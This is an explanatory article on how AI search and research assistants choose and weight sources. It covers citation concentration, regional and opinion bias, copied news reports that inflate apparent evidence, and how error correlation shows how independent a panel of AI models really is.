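Size did help here, since even 7% of 750,000 is over 50,000 responses from women. But the correction also required data on the respondents' traits and the make-up of the electorate, and it required players to vote much like other people with the same traits. The last condition is the most likely to fail. Both vaccine surveys also applied weights and were still wrong, because weights can't correct for a difference between people who answer and people in the same group who don't.

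Documents are harder to reweight than people because there is no census of them. To judge whether a set of search results is representative, a developer first has to decide whether it should represent the outlets people read, the places a question concerns, the published studies, or the opinions of a population. The audits of AI search use several of these benchmarks, which is one reason their figures differ.

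### What AI search and research assistants cite

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers and the BBC, the country's most popular news outlet, in none. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5%. Tobitt's *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (2026) reports from the same research that, on average, 34% of a tool's news citations went to a single brand.

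Suppose the other 66% of citations are spread evenly over 66 outlets. The chance that two random citations come from the same outlet is then 0.34² + 66 × 0.01², or 0.122. The inverse, about 8, is the effective number of outlets, meaning that citations are as concentrated as if the tool cited eight outlets equally often. This number does not show whether the outlets make the same mistakes. *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated* (Nielsen, 2026) compares the think tank's figures with data on how people in Britain reached online news in 2017. The AI tools were more concentrated than any route in the 2017 data, including direct visits to news sites, although most of the 2017 data comes from tracking real users and the AI data comes from test prompts.

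*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared the citations of five AI systems with web traffic in 76 countries. In the median country, citations were between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Gemini) as concentrated as traffic. Some of this extra concentration may be unavoidable, since an answer has room for only a few sources. The systems also ranked outlets similarly, with a median correlation of 0.65, compared with the 0.26 expected if popularity with readers were all the rankings had in common.

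A second assistant still adds some variety. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) covers 366,000 citations from spring 2025. Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, while the BBC, the outlet Perplexity cited most, received 3.2% of Perplexity's.

A narrow pool of sources can be accurate without covering a wide range of views. Yang found that about 90% to 96% of the news sources with a quality rating were rated high. But outlets whose links are shared mainly by Republicans received at most 1.2% of news citations, while those shared mainly by Democrats received 14.5% to 26.3%. The rest went to outlets in the centre. These shares alone don't prove unfair selection, because they don't show how many good articles of each kind the systems could have found.

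AI research assistants also favour some sources over others. In *Robo-Reporters* (2026), a test of four AI agents doing journalistic research, Wikipedia was every agent's top source, at 10% to 20%. When models supply scientific references, they favour famous papers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the genuine references had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations each, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the fields concerned. However, models don't exaggerate every human bias. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reviews evidence that biases by country, gender and ethnicity are weaker in models' reference lists than in human authors'.

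The user's location and language also change the pool. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, sent Google the same health questions from different countries. For questions in English, local websites received 48.2% of citations in Australia, 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. Asking in the national language instead raised the local share from 16.6% to 57.5% in Japan and from 2.7% to 36.4% in South Korea.

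These figures probably understate local content, because Zha and Chang identified it by national web addresses, and a Nigerian hospital may well use a .com address. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental-health answers, found that for questions in Twi, a Ghanaian language, the share of suitable citations was 2.5% by national address, but 37.6% when the researchers also counted pages in Twi on other sites.

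Conventional search already had part of this tilt. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran queries about 1,901 news events in nine countries. For people searching at home in their own language, only 41.3% of the news that search engines returned was domestic, and the share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for four language models from 2024 and early 2025. Results for source diversity were more mixed; for queries in local languages, Grok drew on a wider range of outlets than the search engines did.

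### How one perspective comes to dominate

Regional imbalance begins in the training data. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) traced items in five large collections of captioned images to countries. Europe, North America and Oceania have less than a fifth of the world's people but supplied 60.9% to 76.5% of the items in each collection that the researchers could trace.

If nobody specifies whose opinion a model should give, its answers resemble some people's more than others'. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) recounts a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that OpenAI's models came closest to the opinions of groups resembling the people hired to rate their answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) tested seven later models and found that their answers were closer to public opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada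 and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt. Prompting in a country's own language brought the answers closer to local opinion in over 82% of 240 comparisons.

Differences within countries matter too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used a large European survey and found that models matched the views of people interested in politics better than those of people with no interest, and matched the views of Muslims worst of all the groups examined. The gap was modest, at 0.035 on the study's alignment score.

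*Beyond Marginal Distributions* notes that models' answers also vary less than people's. A developer who uses a model as a stand-in for the public therefore gets a range of opinion that is shifted and too narrow. Sampling the model a thousand times gives a precise estimate of its default opinion rather than the public's, much as Meng's giant poll gives a precise estimate of the wrong number.

Web search adds current information, but its ranking also selects which sources an AI system uses. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on the same day's BBC reporting in six languages. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. One question asked what share of the world's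 merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but English-language sources gave 10–12%, and chatbots answered from those. The test treats the article as correct, so some of these errors are disagreements between sources. Even so, missing or mismatched pages accounted for 71.5% of all errors.

Commercial arrangements affect which sources are available for an AI system to rank. IPPR attributes the uneven use of British outlets partly to the Guardian's licensing agreement with ChatGPT's owner and the BBC's attempts to block AI companies from its content. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell whether a source was chosen because of a contract or an editorial judgement.

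The last view to enter is the model's own prior, meaning what it would answer without the retrieved pages. Suzgun and colleagues found that a model overrode the retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs in 8.2% of the errors they classified. Their questions had short factual answers, and the prior probably has more influence when the pages conflict or the question calls for judgement.

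A model's prior also affects which sources it suggests when it doesn't search. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) found that models answering questions about Canadian news from memory mostly named or recommended a few national outlets that are free to read. Regional papers were almost absent, though the test stories all came from national outlets, which will have contributed to this.

The Japanese and South Korean figures suggest that searching in the local language is an effective remedy, but it can replace one dominant perspective with another. Carragher found that the state-controlled share of citations to a country's outlets rose from 6.0% with English prompts to 16.7% with prompts in the country's own language, mainly because of Russia and China. Developers who want local views should therefore search in several languages and record who controls each source.

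### Critics and false balance

A pool can include every relevant country and language and still lack anyone who disputes its main claims. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write replacements. About 19% of the original citations disputed the cited work or contrasted it with the paper's own, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' citations. In the replacements, 12.5% to 31.1% of critical citations became supportive, while only 3.6% to 7.6% of supportive ones became critical. The models were given only the neighbouring sentences and a few details of the paper, so they were bound to miss some criticism, but that doesn't explain why they turned criticism into support so much more often than the reverse.

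The philosopher Helen Longino argues that losing critics makes a body of knowledge less objective, as well as less fair to the critics. In her account, set out in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and people who all share an assumption rarely notice it. Criticism from people who don't share it can reveal it. She therefore judges communities by four norms. They should have public venues for criticism, respond to it by changing their views where necessary, share public standards for evaluating arguments, and grant "tempered equality" of intellectual authority.

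Under this last norm, a view should not prevail because its holders are rich, powerful or numerous. "Tempered" allows for differences in knowledge. A traffic engineer's estimate of congestion can count for more than a shopkeeper's, but the engineer should still answer any good objection the shopkeeper raises.

Averaging makes poor use of such critics. If one resident in a hundred has seen the original traffic count and the others have seen the misprinted leaflet, her answer barely changes the average. To benefit from her evidence, an aggregator must read her argument as well as count her answer.

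Giving critics equal space can also mislead. In a 2004 study of US newspaper coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that slightly more than half of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it, although the evidence for the two was far from equal. Stating how many experts hold each view may not correct the impression. In experiments Derek Koehler published in 2016, all participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement among the experts and were worse at distinguishing issues with a strong consensus from those without one.

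Longino's norms don't require equal space, and they apply to critics too. Someone who keeps repeating an objection without engaging with the reply isn't taking part in the exchange she describes. It is harder to decide who should judge whether the evidence is unequal. If the majority judges, it may rely on the assumption that the critics question. If critics can claim space simply by disagreeing, anyone who can pay for a campaign can manufacture a controversy. It helps to ask whether researchers have already tested the consensus against the objection. The claim that humans are warming the climate has held up under decades of hostile scrutiny. But when a set of studies all use one untested instrument, their agreement doesn't answer the objection that the instrument is faulty.

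So an aggregator should decide separately which views enter the pool and how much weight each gets in the answer. It can search for the strongest criticism of its draft answer, even if that criticism isn't among the top results, and check it against the evidence. If the criticism holds, the answer should change, even if only one person made it. If it fails, the answer can mention it briefly or leave it out. Evidence can't settle contested value questions this way. A minority position on such a question belongs in the pool because people hold it, although a later summary may still drop it.

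### Equal weights, population weights and track records

Suppose three groups forecast how closing the street will affect takings. The traders' association, with 150 members, expects a fall of 20%. The cycling campaign, with 600 members, expects a rise of 20%, and two transport researchers expect a rise of 5%. The traders' and cyclists' past forecasts have typically been off by 20 percentage points, and the researchers' by 5.

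Weighting each group equally gives a forecast of +1.7%. Weighting groups by size gives +12%. Weighting each forecast by the inverse of its past squared error, which is best if the errors are independent and unbiased, gives +4.4%.

Equal weights require no data and leave the developer little room to favour anyone, so they are a sensible default when nobody reliably knows which sources are better. But someone still has to decide what counts as one source. A company with forty news sites gets forty votes if each site counts separately, but only one if sites are grouped by owner. In Carragher's data, grouping outlets by owner made news traffic 1.3 times as concentrated in the median country. Copied documents cause a similar problem that is harder to detect.

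Population weights are right when the question is what a population thinks, as when the council wants to know whether residents favour the closure. They are hard to justify on a question of fact, because the cyclists' forecast does not become four times as credible when their campaign has four times as many members. They can also make an estimate noisier. Suppose that people under 35 are 40% of the town but wrote only 40 of the 400 letters. Restoring their share means counting each of their letters six times as much as an older resident's. Kish's formula for the effective size of a weighted sample divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 200, so the 400 weighted letters are only as precise as 200 equally weighted ones. That loss of precision may be acceptable if the weighting removes a large bias.

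Weights based on track record are best suited to accuracy, and they can differ greatly from weights based on size. If an independent random sample of 1,000 people is added to Meng's poll of 2.3 million, weighting by number of respondents gives the random sample 0.04% of the total weight, while weighting by effective size gives it about 71%. Meng therefore recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests.

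Weighting sources by track record requires past questions that have known answers and resemble the new one. An outlet that reports national politics accurately may know little about a village dispute. New and small outlets have short records or none, so weighting strictly by record would reinforce the concentration already present in AI search. Starting every source near the average weight and adjusting it as evidence accumulates reduces this problem. It also limits the noise from estimating weights on a short record, a serious concern when combining forecasts. Contested value questions have no record of correct answers.

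The council may need all three rules: track records for the takings, population weights for what residents want, and equal weights for objections that deserve an answer. It should choose the rules before it sees the results, because the cycling campaign has an obvious reason to prefer weights by membership and the traders would do best with equal weights.

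## Tracing copied sources to their origin

Ownership records show when one company runs forty news sites, but no comparable record shows when papers with different owners have printed the same story. Suppose the traders' association surveys its members and issues a press release saying that closing the main street will reduce takings. A news agency summarises the release, and seven papers print the summary. A blogger rewrites it, and another paper adds an interview with a shopkeeper who lost trade during last summer's roadworks. A tenth article uses card-payment data from a nearby town, where takings rose after a closure. A search assistant that counts articles finds nine that support the claim that takings will fall and one that doesn't, but the nine rely almost entirely on one survey.

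To see how far the count can mislead, suppose a source is right about such claims 65% of the time, whichever answer is true, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. Each independent report of a fall then multiplies the odds of a fall by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and each independent report of a rise divides them by the same amount. Nine independent reports of a fall against one of a rise would give odds of about 140 to 1, or a 99.3% probability of a fall. If the nine together are worth only one independent report, the evidence is balanced and the probability is 50%.

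A reprint multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the chance that the paper would print the story if the claim were true, divided by the chance that it would print it if the claim were false. A paper that prints press releases unchecked is equally likely to print true and false ones, so this ratio is 1 and the reprint adds no evidence. If the paper checks releases, and would print 90% of true ones but only 60% of false ones, the ratio is 1.5 and the reprint is evidence for the claim. An article's value as evidence therefore depends on whether its outlet did any work of its own, which a count of articles doesn't show.

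### Copying in the news

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 by their overlapping five-word sequences and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so the near-copies of many articles were missing. Most groups of copies spanned two outlets, but 165 spanned more than ten. An assistant can therefore cite ten outlets equally often and still rely on one story.

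The researchers classified 150 of the matched pairs with help from an AI system. In 52 pairs, both outlets had run the same agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 22 they shared other licensed material. Only 8 pairs reproduced the same press release or statement. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate, such as paywall notices.

Press releases probably matter more than these figures suggest, because reporters often rewrite them and a comparison of word sequences misses rewritten text. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, the comparison linked none of the rewrites to their originals.

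### How people judge repeated reports

In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil tested whether readers notice when articles share an origin. Participants read four optimistic news articles and one pessimistic one about the prospects of Japan's economy. The optimistic articles cited four different primary sources for some participants and the same source for others. Both groups were about equally confident in the optimistic conclusion, even when participants had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable than agreement resting on a single source.

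The participants may have had a reason, since the articles did not rule out that the four economists worked from the same government statistics and so were not fully independent either. In a 2022 study, Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes told participants explicitly that the primary sources were independent, and participants then gave more weight to the claim with several sources. People can distinguish independent sources from repeated ones, but they don't reliably do so unprompted.

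Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann removed this ambiguity in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). They paid participants to estimate a hidden number from four messages. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, noisy signal of the number. One group saw the four signals directly. The other saw A's signal and the averages of A with B, A with C, and A with D. Participants knew how the messages were produced, so they could recover the other three signals by doubling each average and subtracting A's signal.

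Many participants treated the messages as independent instead. For example, if A's signal is 600 and the other three are each 200, the messages are 600, 400, 400 and 400. Their average is 450, while the average of the signals is 300. Simple averaging gives A's signal 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. Participants differed widely, and some got close to the correct answer. Most had the arithmetic skills they needed, and drawing their attention to the underlying signals improved their estimates considerably.

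### How language models respond to repetition

Repeating a document has little effect on a model's accuracy when the documents all agree and the model can't answer from memory. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search step supplies. To rule out answers from memory, they used 1,900 questions about fictional events. Llama 3.1 8B was right 72.6% of the time when given one document containing the answer, 72.1% with five copies of it, and 71.6% with five rewordings. With five documents from different genres, such as news, blogs and encyclopedias, accuracy rose to 87.8%.

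Much of the gain from a varied set may arise simply because it gives a weak model more chances to find one clear statement, while five copies repeat whatever was unclear the first time. Ross and colleagues instead credit the variety of genres itself. But each set of five included an encyclopedia entry, and in a separate comparison on 551 questions, the same model was right 84.6% of the time from an encyclopedia entry alone.

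Copies can affect a model's confidence even when they don't affect its answer. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) duplicated single passages for questions about real facts. The models mostly kept their answers, but how closely their stated confidence matched their accuracy changed.

When documents contradict a model's first answer, rewordings of a single document are more persuasive than different documents. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. On a sample of 200, Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer. Different documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, while rewordings did so in 70% to 77%. In Llama 3.1 70B, different documents were more effective when there were only one or two, but rewordings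 became more effective as the number grew. Repetition had less effect when the model had first seen one document on each side.

Repetition can also outweigh credibility. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that most of the 13 open-weight models they tested preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

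Metales and colleagues tested claims about invented people, so the models had only the reports as evidence. Phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 21% of false claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. When the three copies came from one outlet, it accepted 62%. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference that could be due to chance, but it accepted every claim after three reports in different words. Removing exact copies would not protect such a model, because it apparently treats reworded reports as new evidence.

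Some newer models do respond to the origin of a report. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found that repeating a report shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 percentage points, adding a second speaker who relayed the same report shifted them by 5.7, and giving the second speaker's report its own origin shifted them by 58.7. A separate origin shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. But in a second setup, where the sources' records and the quality of their evidence also varied, independence shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points.

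A model can also identify a relevant fact without using it. Qwen3.8-27B named the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the two sources' records changed none of its choices. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in medicine, where models gave too much credit to separate papers from the same clinical trial. So asking a model whether two reports share an origin is a poor test of whether it will count them correctly.

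### What three reports from one source are worth

An exact copy of a report adds nothing, but many related reports are only partly dependent, like three interviews with the same witness. Shao and colleagues computed weights for such reports, such as 1.70 for three that agree at a correlation of 0.3, in a test designed so that the correct weight could be calculated exactly.

In each of their cases, a claim is true or false, and two sources have each issued three reports about it. Each source forms a view, which is correct with a known probability. Each of its reports then repeats that view or, with another known probability, reverses it by mistake. The researchers chose the two probabilities so that any single report is right 65% of the time, but the dependence between reports (the correlation between their being right) ranges from 0 to 1.

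At a dependence of 0.3, the source's view is right with probability 0.749 and each report reverses it with probability 0.199. If the claim is true, all three reports can affirm it in two ways. The source may be right and all the reports faithful, or the source may be wrong and all the reports reversed:

0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ ≈ 0.387

If the claim is false, the same calculation with 0.749 and 0.251 exchanged gives 0.135. Three affirming reports are 0.387/0.135, or 2.87, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For one report, this ratio is 1.86. Since 1.86 to the power of 1.70 is 2.87, the three reports provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones. The table gives the same calculation for the other levels, along with the resulting probability that the claim is true, starting from 50%.

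| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Added by the second | Added by the third | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 65% |

Even at a modest dependence of 0.3, the third report adds less than a fifth of an independent report. The formula for the effective number of sources gives a similar total of 1.88 for the three reports, but it describes averages rather than yes-or-no reports. When a source's reports split two to one, they are worth exactly one report in the majority's direction at any dependence below 1.

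### When counting each source once backfires

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models 2,976 cases, with and without an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. The prompts stated all the probabilities, so every case had an exact answer. The researchers scored each model by the average squared gap between its probability and the exact one.

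Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect without the instruction, but got worse when they followed it. When the reports were independent, the squared gap rose from almost zero to 0.044, a typical error of 21 percentage points. The instruction did less harm as the reports became more dependent, and it made no difference when they were fully dependent, where counting once is correct.

Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to overcount independent reports. At full dependence, it treated three identical reports as roughly 2.9 independent ones, and the instruction reduced its typical error from 18 percentage points to 3. When the reports were independent, the same instruction raised the error from 12 points to 21. The instruction reduced error at a dependence of 0.6 and above and increased it at 0.3 and below.

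GPT-6 Luna had a different problem. It often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability. With the instruction, its typical error on cases with independent reports fell from 28 points to 25, although it hardly ever gave the answer the instruction called for. Luna was the only one of the four models that the instruction helped on those cases, but a developer who checked only whether models obeyed would have ranked it last.

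Keeping the majority view of each source's reports, instead of the earliest report, would more than halve the harm when reports are independent, because the earliest report sometimes disagrees with the others. A gentler prompt told the model to avoid both overcounting and undercounting, since copies and rewordings add nothing but other reports from one source may add something. This prompt did almost no harm, but it also helped Haiku much less than the strict instruction did when reports were fully dependent.

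In ordinary use, nobody tells a model how strongly the reports depend on one another. When the researchers described the dependence in words instead of giving exact figures, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 before. So the models' earlier near-perfect scores show that they can do the calculation, but not that they can estimate its inputs from a set of web pages.

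### What deduplication throws away

Enke and Zimmermann's example shows the same problem without a language model. Someone who notices that all four messages depend on computer A, and keeps only A's signal, will estimate 600, which is further from the correct answer of 300 than the naive average of 450. Each of the other three messages also contains a signal from B, C or D, which is lost when the message is removed. If all the signals are equally noisy, keeping only A's gives a mean squared error more than twice that of the naive average.

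Derived news reports often contain new material too. In 63 pairs of articles that Metales and colleagues judged to share a source but differ in wording, the later article had typically added its own names and figures. Some of these additions are padding, but others come from a witness or document that the first report lacked. According to Krishna and colleagues, the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide for medical reviews, calls for linking all reports of one study while keeping the useful information from each. For example, a trial's first paper may give the main result and a later one the side effects, and a reviewer needs both but must not count the patients twice.

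Removing duplicates is still worthwhile when verbatim copying is the main danger. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each false claim appeared once and then in ten copies. Showing the judging model only one report from each group of copies reduced its acceptance of the false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points on average. This loss was small partly because most true reports in the simulation had no copies to discard.

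### Tracing a claim

Tracing individual claims works better than tracing whole articles, because one article can take its forecast from a press release and its traffic count from the council. Agency credits, links and phrases such as "according to" often lead back to the origin. Searching for an unusually precise figure, or for a quotation that appears in several articles, may also turn up its earliest appearance. The earliest article found may not be the origin, since two papers may each have summarised a release that the search missed.

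Software can do part of this work. The word-sequence comparison found 92% of reprints that had lost their credit line and their final paragraphs. For rewritten text, Metales and colleagues measured the share of a report's names, numbers and quotations that was missing from an earlier report. Flagging reports with a share below 40% caught 81% to 91% of the models' rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the later articles in the 63 same-source pairs, so a person or a capable model still has to read the attributions.

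The builder then groups the reports by origin. In the main-street example, nine articles belong with the traders' survey and one with the card-payment data. A report of unknown origin should not count as independent by default. The builder can put it in a separate group and calculate the result with and without it.

Within each group, the builder then judges whether each report adds a new observation, another witness or a real check of the claim, rather than just new wording. A useful test is whether the report would have looked different if the claim were false. The seven agency reprints and the blog would have looked the same. The shopkeeper's interview might have differed, although losing trade during roadworks is weak evidence of a permanent closure.

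The reports get weights only after the articles are grouped. The survey might count as one report, the copies as zero and the interview as 0.3. The card data counts as one report against a fall, which leaves a net 0.3 reports in favour and a probability of about 55%. The 0.3 is a guess, but any value from 0 to 1 keeps the probability between 50% and 65%. Grouping the articles correctly matters far more here than the exact weight, since counting them as independent gave 99.3%.

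Once the groups exist, a program can do the weighting, which avoids relying on a model to use what it recognises. If a model does it, the prompt should list the groups and state what each report adds. The developer should then compare that prompt with the plain one on questions with known answers. This test should use the same model as the final system, because Kawada and Kellis (2026) also found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that the same evidence can improve weaker models and harm stronger ones.

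### Signs that the tracing has failed

The simplest test is to add five more reprints of an article that is already in the pool. Neither the answer nor its stated confidence should change. The developer can then repeat the test with reworded copies, which many filters miss. If either test changes the result, the system is still counting copies as separate sources.

Another warning sign is a count of origins that keeps rising in step with the number of articles, because a deeper search into one story should find mostly more copies. Groups of articles that supposedly have separate origins but share a misprint or the same odd rounding probably have the same origin.

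Small detection errors matter most when a decision depends on having two origins, because a single missed copy looks like a second origin. In the simulation by Metales and colleagues, a rule that accepted any claim with two apparent origins let through 57% of the copied false claims. The software recognised each copy 92% of the time, so the chance of missing at least one of ten copies was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

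Signs that a system has merged too many sources can include a group whose witnesses contradict each other, or confidence that stays the same after a second independent source is added. A warning that three reports share one source should reduce their combined weight to about that of one report, but it can lower belief further than that. When told in a note that three reports came from one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim about invented people, including the true ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false ones after a single unlabelled report.

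Graders should check the number of sources and their independence separately, because an answer can cite five articles that all draw on the same original source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) does this in its grading instructions, which first require at least two supporting sources and assess their independence in a later step.

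None of these tests detects outlets that agree on a false story in advance and write it up separately. Their articles share no text and cite no common origin, so only outside information, such as who paid for them, can show that they belong in one group.

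## Measuring how independent a panel of AI models is

Credits, links and shared wording can show that two news reports came from one source. An AI model's answer rarely includes such evidence, so a builder has to judge a panel's independence by comparing its models' mistakes. Correct answers help little, because good models agree on most questions simply by being right.

### From a table of errors to an effective number

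To measure independence, the builder needs questions that have known answers and resemble the questions the panel will face. Each model answers every question without seeing the other models' answers. The builder then makes a table with a row for each question and a column for each model, entering 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

The error correlation of two models is the ordinary correlation between their columns. If the first model is wrong on a share a of the questions, the second on a share b, and both on a share c, then

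**error correlation = (c − ab) / √(a(1−a) × b(1−b))**

Suppose two models each get 30 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 9 questions. If they are both wrong on 18, the correlation between their errors is (0.18 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.43.

If ρ is the average correlation over all pairs of the n models, the effective number of sources is n/(1+(n−1)ρ). The builder still has to compare the majority vote with the best single model, because low correlation doesn't make up for weak models.

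### Nine models worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this procedure to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

Across the 36 pairs of the nine models, error correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.391. The effective number of independent models is therefore 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Five of the nine models give an effective number of 1.96 on average, and adding more models with similar error correlations could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

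Some correlation between models' errors arises because some questions are harder than others. To check how much, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among sentence pairs on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The mean correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the correlation. The estimate became stable with only 200 to 300 sentence pairs.

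The majority was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, which is better than the average member (67.5%) but practically the same as the best one (71.8%). In a simulation of models with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On three further tests, the real majority did worse than the best model.

| Test | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Majority | Best model |
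|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main collection | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Choosing the best model using the same questions it is scored on slightly inflates its score, but with 1,000 questions per test, this is unlikely to explain a 6.5-point gap.

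All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the main sentence pairs, and that answer was right on 290 of them (90.9%). When at least one model gave a different answer, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Agreement was therefore informative, but far less so than a user who assumed the models were independent would think. Nine independent models would have been right about 99.98% of the time when they all agreed.

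Changing the prompt or the voting rule made little difference. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Weighting votes by accuracy raised the majority's score only to 72.2%. For six of the nine models, removing that model made the majority more accurate.

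"Correct" in the sentence tests means the label that most of 100 human annotators chose, and many of the sentences are ambiguous. Kohli drew equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high disagreement among the annotators. On the 51 pairs that all nine models got "wrong", an average of 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Some of the measured error is therefore a minority reading that the models share. But ambiguity is only part of the explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

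The same annotators provide a comparison with people. Ten labels drawn at random from the 100 for each sentence pair were worth 5.79 effective votes, which corresponds to about 5.5 for a panel of nine. This comparison favours people because their own majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make never counts as an error, while a mistake that most models make does. The result shows that the models vary less than people in how they read the sentences, not that people would err more independently on a question of fact.

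### Why different models make the same mistakes

A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used a measure that depends less on how accurate the models are. It covered more than 350 models and calculated how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one set of four-option questions, answered by 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set, answered by 349 models and consisting mostly of ten-option questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

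Even two strangers would probably choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question more often than random choice would predict, because question writers try to make the wrong options tempting. Agreement above chance between models therefore reflects tempting options as well as anything the models have in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which the paper attributes largely to tempting options.

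Models with shared origins tend to make more of the same errors. On the second collection, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture did so about 8 points more often. The company effect was only about 2 points on the first collection. In both collections, more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

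That last finding has at least two possible explanations, which the study doesn't separate. Developers may be converging on similar training data and methods. Or, as models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may be on questions that would mislead almost any reader or whose official answer is wrong. An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000 on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong, and traced some of the agreement on wrong answers to flaws in the test. A builder should therefore read the questions that every model missed before drawing conclusions about the models.

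Choosing models from different companies does not ensure independence. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. But the three most correlated pairs, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family gave an effective number of 1.93, less than the average of 2.09 for sets of seven models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise reports no clear family effect after adjusting for capability and subject. Measured correlations are therefore a better basis for choosing panel members than company names.

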